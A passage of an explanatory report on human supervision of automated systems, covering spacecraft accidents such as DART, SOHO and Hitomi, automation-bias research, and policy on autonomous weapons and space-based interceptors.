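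The older rules, in Part 417, prescribed in detail how to decide when to end a flight. Part 450 replaces them with a single section that sets the performance to be achieved (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*, 2021). The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one accepted way to comply, and companies may propose others. So the company chooses the limits and the regulator reviews them before launch, much as the NRC reviews a reactor's setpoints.

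SpaceX first relied on an autonomous system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The military ranges in Florida and California have since encouraged other companies to switch, because the ranges can then support more frequent launches with fewer staff, radars and command transmitters. NASA's Space Launch System still carried equipment to receive a command from the ground when it first flew in 2022.

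### A correct decision that took effect late

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time. The rocket went off course, and the autonomous system issued the command to destroy it. In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) wrote that the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the delay lasted nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023).

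The software had detected the problem and given the right command, but the explosives didn't break the rocket apart promptly. In the example of the town, 50 more seconds would let the impact point travel another 100 kilometres. Starship was tumbling over the sea and was unlikely to go that far. Still, the case shows that a limit protects people only if engineers know how long the whole response takes, from the first bad reading to the final effect.

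SpaceX's investigation identified 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. The FAA required the company to show that it had completed those affecting public safety before flying again. SpaceX said it had made the system more reliable, according to SpaceNews. On the second flight, in November 2023, the system destroyed the upper stage after the stage's engines shut down early. One successful use is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish a reliability of 99.9 per cent.

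### Why some of these systems worked

The power to override an automatic system doesn't determine whether it succeeds. Pilots could override both Auto GCAS, which succeeded, and MCAS, which failed, and usually nobody can override a rocket's termination system. An override helps only if people know about the system, can recognise that it is wrong and have time to act. When they don't have time, safety depends on what the system does when its information is bad.

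A single device can be acceptable. An airliner carries only one TCAS computer, and BFU notes that airlines may fly for up to ten days with it out of order. If it fails silently, the aircraft loses one layer of protection but keeps flying normally. By contrast, when the vane feeding MCAS failed, the software put a safely flying aircraft into a dive. The number of independent sensors a system needs therefore depends on how much harm a false trigger can do. Auto GCAS is biased towards inaction for that reason. A termination system can't simply be biased the same way, because although a false command would destroy a healthy rocket, a missed one could kill people on the ground.

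The two aircraft at Überlingen are the closest parallel to Plover's case. Suppose another satellite's operator has been promised that Plover will move. If the engineer cancels the burn because she distrusts the calculation, the other satellite will stay on its path because its operator still expects Plover to move. The authorisation should let her cancel a promised burn only if the other operator still has time to respond or the burn itself has become dangerous.

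## Do human supervisors catch the errors of automated systems?

The engineer can cancel a bad burn only if she notices the error. Psychologists have studied how well people notice such errors since airliners and power stations became largely automated. Their results make it doubtful that a person on the loop would catch most of them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the best-known experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work at a simple flight simulator in half-hour sessions. Most of them steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed at either 87.5 or 56 per cent for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

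Participants caught about 82 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33 per cent when it was constant. The difference appeared after some 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges did very well whether or not the reliability varied. So people can monitor a machine closely, but tend to stop when it behaves consistently and they have other work. In the 1960s, by contrast, McCandlish's operators at MIT kept calling up the display because the automatic routines were unreliable.

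Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that a missed fault doesn't prove anyone was careless, because it makes sense to look less often at something that seldom fails. If a gauge leaves its normal range for ten seconds and an operator glances at it every thirty, she will miss two faults in three even if she divides her attention perfectly. This is a concern for spacecraft designers, because more reliable automation gives even a conscientious supervisor less reason to look.

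In one simulated air traffic control task, however, researchers found no evidence that people with a computer aid were worse at noticing the conflicts it missed than people without it.

### Taking over after a failure

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People who lose it may still read every number on the screen without realising that two of them contradict each other. According to slides from SA Technologies, the psychologist Mica Endsley's company, people can lose awareness of the state of both the automation and the machine it controls.

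Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an *expert system*, a program that reasons from stored rules. They compared five arrangements, from a person working alone to full automation. One intermediate arrangement put the person in the loop, and another put them on the loop. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who had kept more control beforehand lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. This favours requiring a person's approval over giving them a veto, but only if the person who approves is still working out the answer.

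A later experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, those who hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

### Approving what the computer recommends

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. This bias leads people to overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it, or to follow wrong advice even when better evidence is available.

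In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 80 students in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

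Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 proposed burns, of which 10 are wrong. If she follows wrong advice as often as those students did, she rejects three or four of the wrong burns. If she also mistakenly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones, she cancels about ten burns that the satellite needed. Her review then makes the satellite safer only if a wrong burn does more than about three times as much harm as a missed one.

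In a recent experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, accepting each value or flagging it as incorrect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Some participants also had to supply the correct value whenever they flagged one, and they missed more errors. An operations team could easily create the same incentive by accident, for example if approving a burn takes one click and rejecting it means designing another.

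Human review can also get worse without a drop in overall accuracy. In a web experiment with 290 people, researchers compared a design that gave participants a recommendation with one that helped them test their own hypotheses. Both groups did equally well overall, but people who received recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Mission managers who count only correct decisions might not notice that their engineers have started to settle for less evidence.

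### From the laboratory to the control room

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers with little training. Flight controllers know their spacecraft, work in teams and can call in the engineers who built it. They also have longer to notice most faults. A gauge in a simulator may stray for a few seconds, while a satellite with a failing battery sends abnormal readings for days.

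Professional experience only partly protects against automation errors, and adding a second person may not help. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave 25 airline pilots a simulated flight that included a false engine-fire message. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although no other instrument indicated a fire. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews missed events and followed wrong advice about as often as individuals did.

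The experiments may also make supervisors look better than they are, because laboratory automation fails several times an hour, while a controller may wait months for a real failure. So their detection rates can't be applied to a particular control room, although the experiments do show convincingly that reliable automation weakens supervision.

Supervising many spacecraft at once makes it harder still. Researchers on robots use a simple estimate of how many machines one person can manage:

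machines per person ≈ (time a machine can run unattended ÷ time it then needs from the person) + 1.

If a satellite can run for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can manage twelve. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell of MIT added to this kind of calculation the time that machines spend waiting for an overloaded operator. In their simulation of independent drones, the estimate fell by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce the twelve satellites to as few as four. The main cause of the delays was lost situation awareness, meaning that the operator didn't realise a machine needed attention.

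Satellites can often wait longer than drones for a controller's attention, but they are more likely to fail together. If a solar storm or a bad software update puts forty satellites into safe mode at once and each needs half an hour of attention, a single controller has twenty hours of work.

### DART: controllers who could only watch

In April 2005, NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART), a spacecraft unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. It was supposed to fly around an old military satellite, MUBLCOM, for most of a day without help from the ground. Less than 11 hours after launch, it hit the satellite. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how.

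DART's software continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared them with its sensors' measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the satellite navigation receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, an error that grows to 108 metres in three minutes if nothing corrects it. The estimate therefore drifted again, and the software reset itself about once every three minutes. Each time, the thrusters wasted fuel correcting errors that weren't real.

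A laser sensor should have solved the problem at close range by measuring the distance to MUBLCOM. But the software switched on that measurement only if DART passed within 6.3 metres of a chosen point, and DART missed this zone by less than 2 metres. The sensor still supplied the direction to MUBLCOM, so DART steered accurately towards it without an accurate distance. DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance function had started 83 seconds earlier, but it used the same false position and couldn't prevent the impact.

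Controllers noticed DART's navigation trouble during the rendezvous and its heavy fuel use as it began its final approach. They could not intervene because DART, like Autonomy-1, could not receive commands. DART's designers thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy.

A receiver would have helped only if controllers had acted early. In the last minutes, any distance DART calculated and sent to Earth would have been as wrong as the one it was using. But controllers had good reason to doubt the navigation before then, and with a receiver they could have held DART at a safe distance while they investigated. Both spacecraft survived the collision, and MUBLCOM resumed operating.

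### SOHO: controllers who acted too soon

SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, and its signals take five seconds to arrive. Controllers lost contact with it early on 25 June 1998. Joint investigators (NASA/ESA, 1998) found no fault on board and traced the loss to errors on the ground.

Safe mode used one gyroscope, gyro A, to control SOHO's roll. A second, gyro B, triggered safe mode if the spacecraft rolled too fast. To reduce wear, staff had changed a stored procedure so that it switched off gyro A after a calibration. They left out the command that would have let safe mode switch gyro A back on.

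On 24 June, another faulty procedure left SOHO's gyro B reading 20 times too high, which triggered safe mode at 7:16 p.m. Eastern time. Controllers corrected gyro B but didn't notice that gyro A was switched off. When they began the recovery, the onboard computer relied on gyro A and fired thrusters to correct a roll that didn't exist. The spacecraft began to spin, gyro B detected the spin, and SOHO entered safe mode again at 10:35 p.m.

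Controllers now saw gyro A reading zero and gyro B reading a changing rotation. They quickly decided that gyro B was broken and switched it off, which also disabled the automatic protection against a fast roll. SOHO spun faster, turned away from the Sun and lost contact at 12:44 a.m.

A person was in the loop for every recovery and had time to act, since engineers had designed safe mode to last at least 48 hours. SOHO had stored its last readings from before each safe mode, and the written procedure required controllers to check them and gyro A before going on. Doing that check at any point in more than five hours would have saved the spacecraft. But the team was following a compressed timetable it had never tried before, and one of its few experts was also dealing with a request from a scientist. A similar shortcut in March had caused a second safe mode but no lasting harm, and the investigators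 thought this had given the team false confidence.

The controllers rejected a correct automatic warning, so this wasn't automation bias. As at Three Mile Island, they overrode a working protection because they trusted a misleading reading. Engineers later regained control of SOHO. All its instruments were on by December, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998), though it no longer had a spare roll gyroscope.

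### Hitomi: data that nobody was watching

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, broke apart in low Earth orbit on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. The Japanese space agency JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes a chain of reasonable-looking automatic responses to a false reading.

Hitomi normally worked out its orientation from gyroscopes and a star tracker. After a turn early that morning, the software reset its estimate of the gyroscopes' error. The estimate jumped, as it had after earlier turns. Measurements from the star tracker should have corrected it, but the tracker briefly dropped out and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was still, but its software calculated that it was turning and used the reaction wheels to counter the rotation, which made the satellite start turning.

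When the star tracker recovered, its correct measurements differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, so the software rejected them. Hitomi also had a Sun sensor, but the software didn't use it to check the orientation. The project had worried that the sensor's narrow view would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations.

Over the next six hours, the reaction wheels neared the limit of the momentum they could store. Hitomi then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. A month earlier, a contractor's employee had prepared new thruster settings with a tool that had no manual and that he hadn't used for this job before. He entered negative numbers where the tool required positive ones. Nobody ran the settings through the simulator, and JAXA sent them to the satellite without noticing the error. With these settings, the thrusters made Hitomi spin faster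 until its solar panels broke off, at about 10:37 Japanese time.

Ground stations in Spain and Australia had contact with the Hitomi satellite three times between the start of its rotation and its breakup, for 38 minutes in all. The data showed an abnormal orientation, and the first contact came more than four and a half hours before the breakup. But JAXA was using the contacts only to measure the satellite's orbit, so nobody was monitoring the data.

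The designers had discussed an automatic alarm for when the software stopped using the star tracker. They left it out because controllers could watch for this in the telemetry, but they didn't properly explain the task to the controllers, who never did it.

### What failed in each case

| | DART, 2005 | SOHO, 1998 | Hitomi, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | The zone for switching to laser ranging was too small | Safe mode depended on a gyroscope that a procedure had turned off | No limit used the Sun sensor to detect a wrong orientation |
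| Data | Biased speed reading | Gyro A read zero because it was off | False rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour |
| Supervision | Controllers saw trouble but had no command link | Controllers had a link but didn't read the stored data | Ground stations received the data but nobody monitored it |
| Human decision | Before launch: an untested late change to the navigation software | During the emergency: turning off the working gyroscope | Four weeks earlier: sending untested thruster settings |

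All three accidents combined several failures. *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) quotes Scott Croomes, who led the DART investigation, as saying "There was not one single cause". In each accident, the final safeguard also depended on something that had already gone wrong. DART's collision avoidance used the faulty navigation, SOHO's safe mode needed the gyroscope that was off, and Hitomi's safe mode used the wrong settings. NASA's investigators recommended that future rendezvous craft have a separate sensor for avoiding collisions.

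Accident reports leave out the times when supervisors succeed. Controllers stopped the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 when it stalled, and ESA's staff moved Aeolus in time. The three accidents therefore show how supervision fails, but not how often.

### What makes supervision better

Several changes improve how well people supervise automated systems, though some obvious ones don't. That counts against the conclusion pessimists draw from this record, that a human supervisor is mostly there to take the blame.

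When Indramani Singh and colleagues repeated the 1993 experiment in 1997 with the automated task in the middle of the screen, people still monitored it poorly if its reliability was constant. Showing people the information that could prove the automation wrong helps more than moving the display. SOHO's new control room could display the readings stored before a safe mode, which would have made it obvious that gyro A was off, but nobody called them up. The team soon moved back to the old control room, where the display was so inconvenient that someone had filed a complaint about it in 1994.

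The wording of a warning matters too. In three experiments with medical decisions, Vicente and Matute found that telling people how often an AI was wrong protected them better from adopting its bias than giving the same figure as its accuracy (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*). A screen for approving burns could therefore show "wrong in 4 of the last 100 cases" instead of "96 per cent accurate".

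Training works best when it includes failures of the automation. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 engineering students, who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the computer could be wrong. Some students still followed a wrong diagnosis. In the study of two-person crews, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing problems that the computer hadn't reported.

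Alarms can help with those unmentioned problems, as long as the alarms are few. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms. If a system is meant to raise alarms only for exceptions, most of them need to be real, which is difficult to achieve when faults are rare. Suppose a constellation of 1,000 satellites has one fault a day, and its alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off each day for 1 per cent of healthy satellites. Controllers would get about eleven alarms a day, ten of them false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alarms real.

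In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect warning and diagnostic systems and found that a system that was right less than about 70 per cent of the time was worse than none. Having too few alarms can also be dangerous. On the SOHO spacecraft, three of the four battery regulators had been disconnected for months without anyone noticing, and the investigators recommended extending automatic checks to all its telemetry if possible.

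Practice can help people catch the errors of automated systems. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave the automated task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation took over again, these participants caught more of its failures than people who had never done the task by hand. Hitomi's controllers had rehearsed the first day in orbit and normal operations, but not a change of thruster settings. JAXA has since decided that settings that engineers couldn't verify before launch must first be tested in a simulator or an equivalent way.

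A mission can also measure how well its supervisors catch errors by planting some. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave education experts (working teachers in Greece, according to PsyPost) student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They labelled the mark as coming from a person or an AI, and measured how fair the teachers' corrections were. An operator could similarly include wrong burns in a simulated review. If engineers caught all of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be below 10 per cent.

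### When a person can really stop the machine

A supervisor can stop a wrong action only if several things go right in succession:

chance of stopping it = chance of having a link × chance of noticing in time × chance of deciding correctly × chance that the stop command works.

Multiplying 90, 33, 80 and 95 per cent gives about 23 per cent. Each figure applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, a fault that turns an antenna away from Earth removes both the link and the information. On DART, the chance was zero however alert the controllers were.

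Supervisors need enough time to think, free of other work, and rehearsals can show how much. SOHO's controllers nominally had two days, but their timetable left them only hours.

They also need some information from outside the system they are checking. For Plover, the engineer could compare the satellite's own estimate of its position with radar tracking. If she sees only a probability of collision and an "approve" button, she can't check the answer before approving it.

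A controller has authority if she can stop the action without first persuading the people who want the pictures. The SOHO investigators found that no manager at either agency was clearly responsible for the spacecraft's safety, and that this arrangement encouraged decisions in favour of science. A controller who has to justify every lost observation will hesitate to intervene, particularly when most alarms are false.

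The means of stopping has to work during the fault that makes it necessary, and leave the spacecraft somewhere safe. Plover's withdrawal command needs a receiver that works while the satellite is tumbling, and a valve that closes even if the main computer has crashed. Engineers can test both before launch by sending the command to a replica of the satellite with a stuck thruster and a frozen computer.

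## What changes when the decision is to use force?

Unlike debris, an adversary can learn Plover's avoidance rule and exploit it. Suppose an adversary flies a small craft that looks like debris close to Plover twice in a week. Plover makes both burns it is authorised to make in seven days, so on the third pass it needs the engineer's approval to move. If the adversary also jams the radio link, she can't give it. The limit protects Plover against faulty software, but it also lets the adversary predict when Plover won't be able to move.

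Secrecy would help against this, but it would make ordinary collision avoidance harder. SpaceX publishes its threshold and shares its satellites' planned paths so that other operators know what to expect, but a military operator has good reasons not to do either.

Mistakes also do more harm. A needless avoidance burn uses a few grams of Plover's propellant, while a weapon fired at the wrong target can kill people or start a war. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Their data would have satisfied any rule that authorised a response to five detected launches, because Petrov's doubt rested on his own expectation of an attack, which such a rule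 would not have taken into account.

The law of armed conflict adds two judgements. *Distinction* means attacking only military targets. *Proportionality* means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law also protects wounded or surrendering soldiers. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can recognise the signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting.

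A missile in flight has nobody aboard and can't surrender, so a commander can settle much of the question of distinction between military and civilian targets beforehand by restricting a weapon to missiles in flight. This is harder with satellites, because a commercial satellite may switch from carrying an army's messages to carrying a hospital's within a day. Destroying it could also leave fragments that threaten other satellites for years. An estimate of civilian harm made in advance may be wrong a few months later.

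### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator on the loop can override it.

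Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they don't have to approve each shot. American diplomats explained at United Nations talks in 2018 that the appropriate level differs between weapons and situations, and that a person can exercise judgement by choosing to activate a weapon that then finds its own targets. Because the standard is flexible, one policy can cover both a torpedo and a missile defence, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular weapon complies.

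The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator again. This is authorisation in advance, with an operating envelope and a fallback.

Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

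Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review. Under an operator's supervision, they may engage objects but not people, to stop attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to decide on each one. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is the standard example. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 5 kilometres to a ship in 17 seconds, so the crew switches on automatic mode beforehand and supervises. The exemption covers local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles and, since 2023, defence of deployed uncrewed craft. An interceptor that protects a continent from orbit isn't obviously local, so it would probably need the full review.

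Defences can kill the wrong people even when humans supervise them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew of two. The software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that training had taught operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,500, it would have produced about as many false targets as real ones.

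The directive may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the directive's definitions because people routinely confuse its categories. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

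### Three minutes to hit a missile

Space-based interceptors would be small rockets in orbit, designed to hit a ballistic missile during its *boost phase*, while its engines are still burning. At that stage the missile is bright and hasn't yet released its warheads or any decoys. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes, and a liquid-fuel one for four or five.

An infrared satellite might detect a missile with a 180-second burn after 30 seconds, once the missile has climbed above the clouds. Tracking it well enough to aim might take another 30 seconds. That leaves 120 seconds of the burn for both human approval and the interceptor's flight. The signal takes well under a second, even through a relay satellite.

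So there is time for a person to approve the shot, but every second she uses shortens the interceptor's reach. Interceptors circle the Earth, and the defender needs enough of them that one is always close to any launch site. Each covers a circle whose area grows with the square of its reach. Roughly,

number of interceptors needed ∝ 1 ÷ (interceptor speed × flight time)².

The table assumes an average speed of 4 kilometres per second and, for illustration, that 1,000 interceptors would be enough if nobody had to approve the shot.

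| Time for approval | Flight time left | Reach | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 seconds | 480 km | 1,000 |
| 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 360 km | About 1,800 |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 240 km | 4,000 |
| 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 km | 16,000 |
| 120 seconds | None | None | No number is enough |

Against a missile that burns for four minutes, waiting 30 seconds for human approval would require only 44 per cent more interceptors. Whether a person can be in the loop therefore depends partly on how long the enemy's fuel burns and partly on how many interceptors the defender can afford.

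Thirty seconds is also very little time to exercise judgement. A commander could check that several sensors agree and that nobody has announced a launch from that site, but not much more. The experiments on automation bias suggest that she would usually accept the computer's recommendation. A country that pays for 800 extra interceptors to keep her in the loop might get only a small improvement in safety.

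People can make the slower decisions beforehand. They can choose which launch areas the system covers, which directions of flight count as a threat, how many interceptors it may fire at one missile and when its permission to fire ends. In peacetime, they could require approval for each shot and accept that some missiles would get through. In a crisis, they could authorise automatic firing for 12 hours over one region and then decide whether to renew the authorisation.

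The hardest condition to write is the one that excludes harmless rockets. In its first two minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile. Excluding announced launches would help, but an adversary could announce an attack as a satellite launch, and honest announcements don't always reach the people who need them. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile and alerted President Yeltsin. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the operators.

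### What Golden Dome officials have said

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile-defence programme in January 2025. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*, leaked presentations from that August showed four layers of interceptors, one in space and three on land. Long-range missiles fly for about half an hour, so the crews of some land-based interceptors would have minutes to decide. Getting human approval in time is hardest in the space layer.

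That layer may never be built. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, no longer speaks of it as certain, because industry may not be able to supply it at an affordable price. By August 2026, 12 competitors had passed the first of four milestones. The Pentagon won't decide on production until companies have shown that the interceptors are feasible, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026).

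Officials have been vague about human control. Defense One (2025) reported that at an industry event in August 2025 they gave no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice. The clearest account came from a contractor, Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, who described moving people from in the loop to on the loop. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said that AI and autonomy would play a larger role and change how the United States uses its weapons (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026).

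According to Defense Daily, Guetlein has since said that he wants commanders to be able to choose how much of the process is automated, "from none to fully automated", and that he expects them to choose more automation as a battle becomes too fast for humans to react.

Guetlein is right that waiting for human approval could lose an engagement in the boost phase, where a half-minute delay reduces an interceptor's reach by a quarter. But an adjustable level of automation only moves the human decision earlier. With three minutes between launch and burnout, nobody can usefully change the setting after the first missile rises, so a commander has to choose it based on warnings that an attack might come. The important details are who may select full automation, on what evidence and for how long. Guetlein's quoted remarks don't cover these, or whether a space-based interceptor could fire at a single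 unexpected missile in peacetime without human approval.

### Moving out of the way

Military satellites also need to protect themselves. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit that has seconds to evade an approaching craft or use countermeasures. It argues that a "massive light-time delay" makes human control impossible, and that the Space Force should therefore define in advance what each satellite may decide.

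The delay in this example is small, since a signal takes 0.12 seconds to reach geostationary orbit. Craft that share an orbit also tend to approach each other slowly. One that closes from 50 kilometres at 10 metres per second takes 83 minutes to arrive, which gives a person enough time to approve a burn if sensors detect the approach early. The article's better argument is that an attacker may jam the link, which would prevent any approval from arriving.

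Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warn that a weapon designed to strike a satellite in low orbit may allow only minutes for a response, and that unexpected behaviour by AI could escalate a conflict. Even a quick response may not save the satellite. If it changes its velocity by 1 metre per second five minutes before impact, it will be only about 300 metres from where it would otherwise have been, and a homing weapon can correct for that.

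Evasion and countermeasures need different permissions, although The Space Review treats them as one problem. An evasive burn normally harms nobody, but an automatic attack on an approaching craft could destroy a harmless inspection satellite and start the conflict it was meant to prevent. A sensible authorisation would let the satellite move by itself but require a person to approve any action that would damage another spacecraft, even at the risk of losing the satellite.

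An adversary might also exploit evasion by approaching an early-warning satellite to make it turn away from a launch site. The permission to evade should therefore limit how far the satellite may move and require it to keep its sensors on the region it is watching.

The Space Review also recommends that each satellite securely record its autonomous decisions while it is out of contact, so that commanders can audit them later. An audit would help commanders decide what to authorise next time, but it can't undo an escalation that has already begun.

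### Who gets the satellite link

Some military decisions in orbit don't look like decisions about force. When demand for satellite links exceeds capacity, software chooses within milliseconds whose messages get through, under rules that people wrote months earlier. Other software chooses which sensors watch which places. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* accepts that no process with a person in the loop could keep pace, but objects that when a learned model makes the choice, nobody may be able to establish afterwards why a military unit or a hospital lost its connection.

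These choices can determine whether a weapon works. Suppose a tracking satellite can watch only one of two launch areas closely, and software assigns it to the northern one. A missile is then launched from the southern area, and the interceptors get a usable track 30 seconds late. Their reach falls from 480 to 360 kilometres, just as it would if a person had taken 30 seconds to approve the shot.

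Directive 3000.09 wouldn't cover the satellite's assignment, because it applies to weapon systems, not unarmed ones. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive might then cover the tracking satellite, but probably not the hospital's connection.

As a remedy, The Space Review proposes requiring suppliers to record three things for each decision: what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it considered and how it scored them, and which version of the model it used. It also recommends that the armed forces agree priorities with commercial operators in peacetime, compensate them for lost revenue, and name a person who can override an allocation in an emergency.

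The records seem well worth having, since engineers can't correct a rule without knowing why it produced a bad result. But like the satellite's log, they come too late to help the unit that lost its link. The person with the power to override could help that unit, but only after somebody notices that the link is gone.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Those that want binding rules argue that people must keep control over decisions to kill, and that voluntary guidelines won't restrain armies that expect to gain from ignoring them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

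The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). In space, this restriction would still let an interceptor engage a ballistic missile automatically, because the missile is military by nature. But an autonomous weapon couldn't attack a commercial satellite that carries an army's messages, since the satellite is military only because of how the army uses it.

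Other states think existing law is enough and want to decide for themselves how to apply it. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September 2026, where Russia's delegate agreed that human control matters but said each state should choose its form. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said references to human control shouldn't require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

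The two camps are closer on substance than this suggests. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that they can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. The draft doesn't call for approval of each shot. Most of its limits resemble those in Plover's authorisation.

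The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained in the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced others to delete important paragraphs at the last minute. States still disagreed about whether the result should become law.

The member states did not settle this in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early on 21 November, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have the experts report back in 2028. They made no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the result a significant achievement.

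The 2025 draft doesn't mention outer space. Its definition covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator, including one that destroys only objects, so an automatic interceptor in orbit would seem to qualify. Diplomats discuss weapons in space mainly in a separate UN working group. The Secure World Foundation (2026), which promotes the peaceful use of space, made a statement to that group in July. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found no binding international rules that explicitly address AI in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors.

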